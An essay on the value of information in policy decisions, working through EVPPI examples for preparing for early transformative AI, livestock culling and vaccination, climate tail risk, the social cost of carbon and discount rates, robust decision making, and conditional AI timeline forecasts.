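Suppose a government can prepare now for an early arrival of very capable AI, which has a probability of 0.3. Preparing costs 2 units whether or not the AI arrives early. If the government doesn't prepare and the AI does arrive early, the damage is 10 units, so the expected damage from not preparing is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. This is more than the cost of preparing, so the government should prepare.

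If it could find out first, it would prepare only when the AI was going to arrive early, and its average cost would fall to 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. Knowing is therefore worth 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. This is the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. "Perfect" means that the government learns the true value of an input, and "partial" means that its other inputs stay uncertain. For an input X:

EVPPI of X = min over actions of E[cost] − E[min over actions of E[cost | X]]

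The first term is the average cost of the best action under present knowledge. The second is the average cost if the government learns X before choosing. Analysts who count benefits instead of costs replace each minimum with a maximum, as in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016).

According to *Value of Information* (2017), the EVPPI is an upper limit on what any data about X alone could be worth. Real studies are worth less because their results contain errors. Suppose a study detects 80% of early arrivals and gives a false alarm for 20% of late ones. After an alarm, the chance of an early arrival is 63% and the government prepares. Without an alarm, the chance is 10% and it doesn't. The average cost is then 1.36, so the study is worth 0.64, less than half the EVPPI of 1.4.

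Preparing pays whenever the chance of an early arrival is above 0.2, the ratio of the two costs. Suppose "early" means that 10³¹ FLOP is enough to train a transformative AI. The four sets of weights tried earlier on Cotra's hypotheses give these results:

| Weights | Chance that 10³¹ FLOP is enough | Average cost of not preparing | Best action | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's pessimistic limits | 7% | 0.7 | Don't prepare | 0.6 |
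| Cotra's own | 17% | 1.7 | Don't prepare | 1.4 |
| Equal | 24% | 2.4 | Prepare | 1.5 |
| Double for the two cheapest | 31% | 3.1 | Prepare | 1.4 |

Cotra's weights and equal weights give almost the same median requirement but lead to opposite actions. Knowing the uncertain quantity is most valuable when the decision is close.

### A dominant input that changes nothing

In the illustrative forecast, the compute gap accounts for more than 70% of the variance in the arrival date. Suppose a safety measure costs 2 today and prevents a loss of 10 whenever the AI arrives. Economists use a discount rate, here 3% a year, to count later losses for less. If the gap is 8, 12 or 16 orders of magnitude, the AI arrives in 14, 22 or 29 years, and the loss counts as 6.5, 5.3 or 4.3 today. The measure is worth its cost in all three cases. It would stop being worth its cost only if the wait exceeded 54 years,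 which would take a gap of about 30 orders of magnitude, more than four standard deviations above the mean. Every plausible gap leads to the same action, so learning its size is worth practically nothing for this decision.

At a discount rate of 10%, the same measure is worthwhile only if the AI arrives within 17 years. Without more information, the best action is to skip it, and learning the gap is worth about 0.3. The forecast and its variance shares are the same at both discount rates.

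*Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) uses the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) to rank uncertain inputs when assessing whether a structure is safe. Engineers can calculate it from the model runs they already have. The calculation is harder for forecasters because it also needs a list of possible actions and the cost of each, which AI forecasts rarely include.

### Culling, vaccinating and reopening

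In 2001 an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock cost about £8 billion, and scientists disagreed about how many animals to kill to stop it. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) re-examined the choice by comparing four strategies in a model of 188,496 farms, under three assumptions about how far the disease spreads between farms. The table gives the cost of lost livestock in millions of pounds.

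| Animals killed | Short-range spread | Spread as in 2001 | Long-range spread | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On infected farms only | 85 | 5,129 | 284 | 1,833 |
| Also on farms exposed to infection | 55 | 1,901 | 221 | 726 |
| Also on neighbouring farms | 82 | 1,162 | 378 | 541 |
| On infected and exposed farms, and all within 3 km | 260 | 2,538 | 382 | 1,060 |

(The paper's table has 221 for neighbouring farms under long-range spread, but its averages come out right only with 378.)

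Killing animals on neighbouring farms has the lowest average cost. A government that knew how the disease would spread would choose this strategy only if it spread as in 2001, and would otherwise stop at exposed farms. That knowledge would cut the average cost by £61.2 million, or 11%, to £479.5 million. The cost of the chosen strategy varies by more than £1 billion across the three assumptions, so most of the uncertainty about the cost doesn't affect the decision. When Shea and colleagues gave half the weight to spread as in 2001, the saving fell to £45.9 million.

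They also tested adaptive management, in which officials plan from the start to change course as they learn. They let the government switch strategy once, after a month, and assumed it would know by then how the disease spreads and could switch for free. With equal weights, the best first step is the milder strategy, which stops at exposed farms, and the plan recovers a third of the £61.2 million. With half the weight on spread as in 2001, it recovers less than 2%, because the government starts with neighbouring farms anyway and learns too late to save much.

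The value of resolving an uncertainty also depends on what people are able to do. In a simulated measles outbreak, modelled on one in Malawi in 2010, the choice was whether to vaccinate children up to age 5, 10 or 15 when the ages of the people without immunity were uncertain. Learning those ages would prevent the most cases, about 10,000 out of 84,000, when health workers could give around 35,000 doses a day. With far fewer doses, a wider campaign would be too slow even if older children needed it, and with far more, health workers could vaccinate widely without knowing the ages.

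Planning to learn can change the best first action. *Anticipating future learning affects current control decisions* compares passive adaptive management, which responds to evidence as it arrives, with active management, which also considers how much officials will learn from each action. In its example, officials don't know how well a vaccine works and can find out only by vaccinating people, and the two approaches can lead to different actions at the start of an outbreak. Officials could learn much less along the way about an anchor like the compute requirement, because the decisive evidence comes only with success.

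Sometimes models produce very different forecasts but support the same decision. The 17 models in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* gave widely varying infection forecasts for a county of 100,000 people that reopened all its workplaces at once, but all ranked this as the worst of four options for infections. Their rankings on the other measures of health generally agreed too. In the combined forecast, immediate reopening led to a median of 48,100 infections over six months, compared with 8,527 if workplaces stayed closed. The research teams looked for an assumption that would reverse the ranking, which would have been the first thing to research, but found no obvious one.

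Agreement on the ranking did not settle the policy, because ranking the options by how many days workplaces stayed closed gave exactly the reverse order. Waiting until cases fell to 5% of their peak protected health less well than staying closed, though the teams had hoped the difference would be small. Someone still had to judge how many infections were worth accepting for 55 more days of work, which can't be determined with an epidemiological model.

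### When the tail decides

Averaging costs over the possible outcomes works when the worst outcomes are bounded. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that the worst outcomes of climate change may be unbounded. A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. If damage grows faster than that probability falls, outcomes that nobody has seen dominate the average.

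Weitzman took 22 studies of climate sensitivity to imply a 5% chance of a value above 7 °C and a 1% chance of one above 10 °C. Warming may release greenhouse gases from thawing soils, so Weitzman added an estimated 0.067 to the feedback factor f. In the formula 1.2/(1 − f), this raises 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. Weitzman rounded these to 10 and 20 °C and called them extremely crude guesses.

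Later evidence has cut this tail. Sherwood's assessment put the 5% level at 4.7 °C, which becomes 6.4 °C with the same addition. Under the assessment's alternative prior, the 5% level is 5.7 °C, which becomes 8.4 °C. That gap supports part of Weitzman's case, because it shows how much the far tail depends on what people assumed before seeing any data.

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist behind DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Nordhaus reduced the argument to two exponents. Let c be consumption, meaning the goods and services people have to live on. As c falls towards zero, suppose that the harm grows like c^(1−α) and the probability density shrinks like c^k. A higher α means a stronger aversion to risk, and a lower k means a fatter tail. The average harm is finite only if

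2 + k − α > 0

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the left side is 1, and each further halving of consumption adds half as much to the average harm as the previous one. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, the left side is −0.5, and each halving adds 1.4 times as much as the previous one, so the total has no limit. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to produce Weitzman's result.

Nordhaus also objected that a society that believed a harm could be unlimited would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. He thought it more realistic to treat the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. Weitzman's theorem also doesn't include policies. If nothing could prevent the very worst outcomes, they would make no difference to which policy is best.

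Weitzman had seen the first problem and put a limit on the harm, by analogy with the value governments place on saving a life. The answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to set. According to Dethier, who has written about the methods of climate economics, the two disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in a political decision.

I think Nordhaus is right about the theorem, but the practical warning still holds. He offers a good test of whether the tail matters. Someone deciding how far from a fault line to allow buildings might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the safe distance settles at around 100 metres, the planner can ignore the rest of the tail. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on the cut-off. Nordhaus found no clear evidence that the tail dominates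 for climate change, because past climates limit how high climate sensitivity could be and historical collapses in consumption were not extreme enough, but he accepted that tails sometimes matter a great deal.

### A dominant input that research cannot settle

The social cost of carbon is the total harm, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Because the gas stays in the air for so long, much of the harm comes late, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as $5 today at 3% a year and $23 at 1.5%.

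Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, ran 10,000 simulations for each of four discount rates:

| Discount rate in the near term | Mean cost per tonne | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $80 | $12–197 |
| 2.5% | $118 | $23–280 |
| 2% (preferred) | $185 | $44–413 |
| 1.5% | $308 | $94–626 |

A rule that cuts emissions for $50 a tonne passes at every rate. One that costs $100 a tonne passes at three of them but fails at 3%, so the decision on that rule depends on the choice of rate.

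An older version of DICE gave $44. Better climate and economic projections raised this to $59, new estimates of damage raised it to $80, and lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% raised it to $185. Rennert and colleagues attribute 74% of the increase to the lower discount rate. That share depends partly on the scale, because the lower rate multiplies whatever damage the other changes have already added. On a logarithmic scale, the lower rate accounts for 58% of the increase.

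The discount rate follows roughly from a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + η × growth in consumption per person

Economists can forecast growth, but the discount rate also depends on η, which describes how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people, and ρ, the pure rate of time preference, which is how much less a harm counts merely because it happens later. For the 2% rate, Rennert and colleagues used a ρ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24. They chose 2% because real interest rates had fallen and a survey of academic economists pointed to a similar figure. Both are evidence about how people treat the future, but neither can show how much the welfare of people born in 2150 ought to count. The German environment agency's estimate rises from $223 a tonne with a ρ of 1% to $777 with a ρ of zero.

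The social cost of carbon depends on more than the discount rate. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies, with a mean of $132 and a median of $39. Discounting was the largest source of the differences, but it accounted for only 25% of the variance they could explain, about as much as the choice of model. Another 13% came from whether climate change slows economic growth or only lowers output for a while, which is a question of fact.

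One estimate of the social cost of carbon, with a mean of $283, reweights the published literature to match experts' views about models and discount rates. The economists surveyed had an average discount rate of 2.3%, against 3.4% in the published studies. Sampling from their answers treats a disagreement about values as if it were uncertainty about a fact. There is no true rate of pure time preference (ρ) to discover, so the expected value of learning it (its EVPPI) has no meaning, and a single average hides the choice from the people who should be making it. Estimates can also rise without new evidence about the climate. Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, finds that they have trended upwards as ethical views have changed.

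### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robust decision making starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed it for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that searching for predictions can be counterproductive in such cases.

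Analysts run a model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs, without asking which are likely. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of the runs in which the plan misses its goals, such as "fast growth and a small gap". The planners change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.

In an early application, RAND researchers compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together and neither. Using a model with 30 uncertain inputs, they built 1,611 futures that all matched the history of 1950 to 2000 but differed up to tenfold in emissions by mid-century. They scored each policy by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best policy in the same future. The tax alone did best where new technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Tax and subsidy together did best elsewhere, and lost little even where the tax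 alone was better. The researchers then used a program to search the inputs they had not yet examined for a counter-example, and found none.

Applied to the illustrative forecast, the method shifts attention from the anchor to the growth of effective compute. A ten-year programme of preparation fails if compute closes the gap sooner. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, this happens for gaps below 5.6 orders of magnitude, and the chance of failure is about 5%. If it grows 10.7-fold, this happens for gaps below 10.3 orders of magnitude, and the chance is about 33%. Planners can't measure the gap, but they can measure growth every year and shorten the programme if growth speeds up.

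The method still requires judgement. "Robust" has several definitions, and they can favour different policies. In the foot-and-mouth table, killing animals on neighbouring farms has the lowest worst-case cost and the smallest maximum regret, £157 million against £739 million for stopping at exposed farms. But stopping at exposed farms is cheapest in two of the three futures, which is the test RAND's analysts come closest to using. Someone also has to choose the range of each input. If the list of futures includes a very extreme one, the choice under a worst-case rule will depend entirely on that future, much as in Weitzman's argument.

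### Stating what a forecast depends on

A forecaster who can't narrow the anchor can state the result separately for several values of it. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* does this for the social cost of carbon, in dollars per tonne:

| Discount rate | Warming held to 1.5 °C | 2 °C | 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 910 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Medium | 400 | 510 | 710 |
| High | 84 | 93 | 110 |

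An older, lower damage estimate makes every figure slightly less than a third as large. Readers can find the row that matches their values and see that the temperature hardly matters if they discount heavily. But the table doesn't give the probability of each temperature, so a reader who needs one number has to supply the probabilities and may instead pick the most convenient cell.

The IPCC reports many effects by warming level. In its 2021 report, extreme heat that used to come once in ten years comes about four times as often at 1.5 °C of warming, and more than nine times as often at 4 °C. These figures don't depend on the disputed value of climate sensitivity, so they stay usable if estimates of sensitivity change. But they leave out when each level of warming will arrive, which someone building a sea wall needs to know. Some effects also depend on time as well as temperature, since ice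 sheets keep melting for centuries after warming stops.

For AI, a conditional forecast would give one date for each compute requirement. Cotra's report came close to this by setting out each hypothesis separately. But a table of these dates is conditional only on the inputs it lists, and every row of Cotra's would have assumed the same slow algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project gives its dates on the condition that nobody deliberately slows development, so they don't reflect how probable a slowdown is.

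Forecasters can also say in advance which observation would change their minds, and by how much. Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs imply a coding uplift of 3.3 by February 2027. If a trial that February found 2.5 instead, uplift − 1 would have grown from 1 to 1.5 in six months, a doubling time of about ten months. The forecast date for an Automated Coder would then move from May 2028 to spring 2030. Publishing this conditional forecast before the trial would make it harder to explain the result away.

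The rule would still depend on a good measurement. A trial that understates uplift, as METR suspects its own does, would move the date for the wrong reason. An advance statement also covers only the observations the forecaster thought to list. It doesn't give the probability of the listed result either, so a forecaster can name a test that is almost certain not to count against the forecast.
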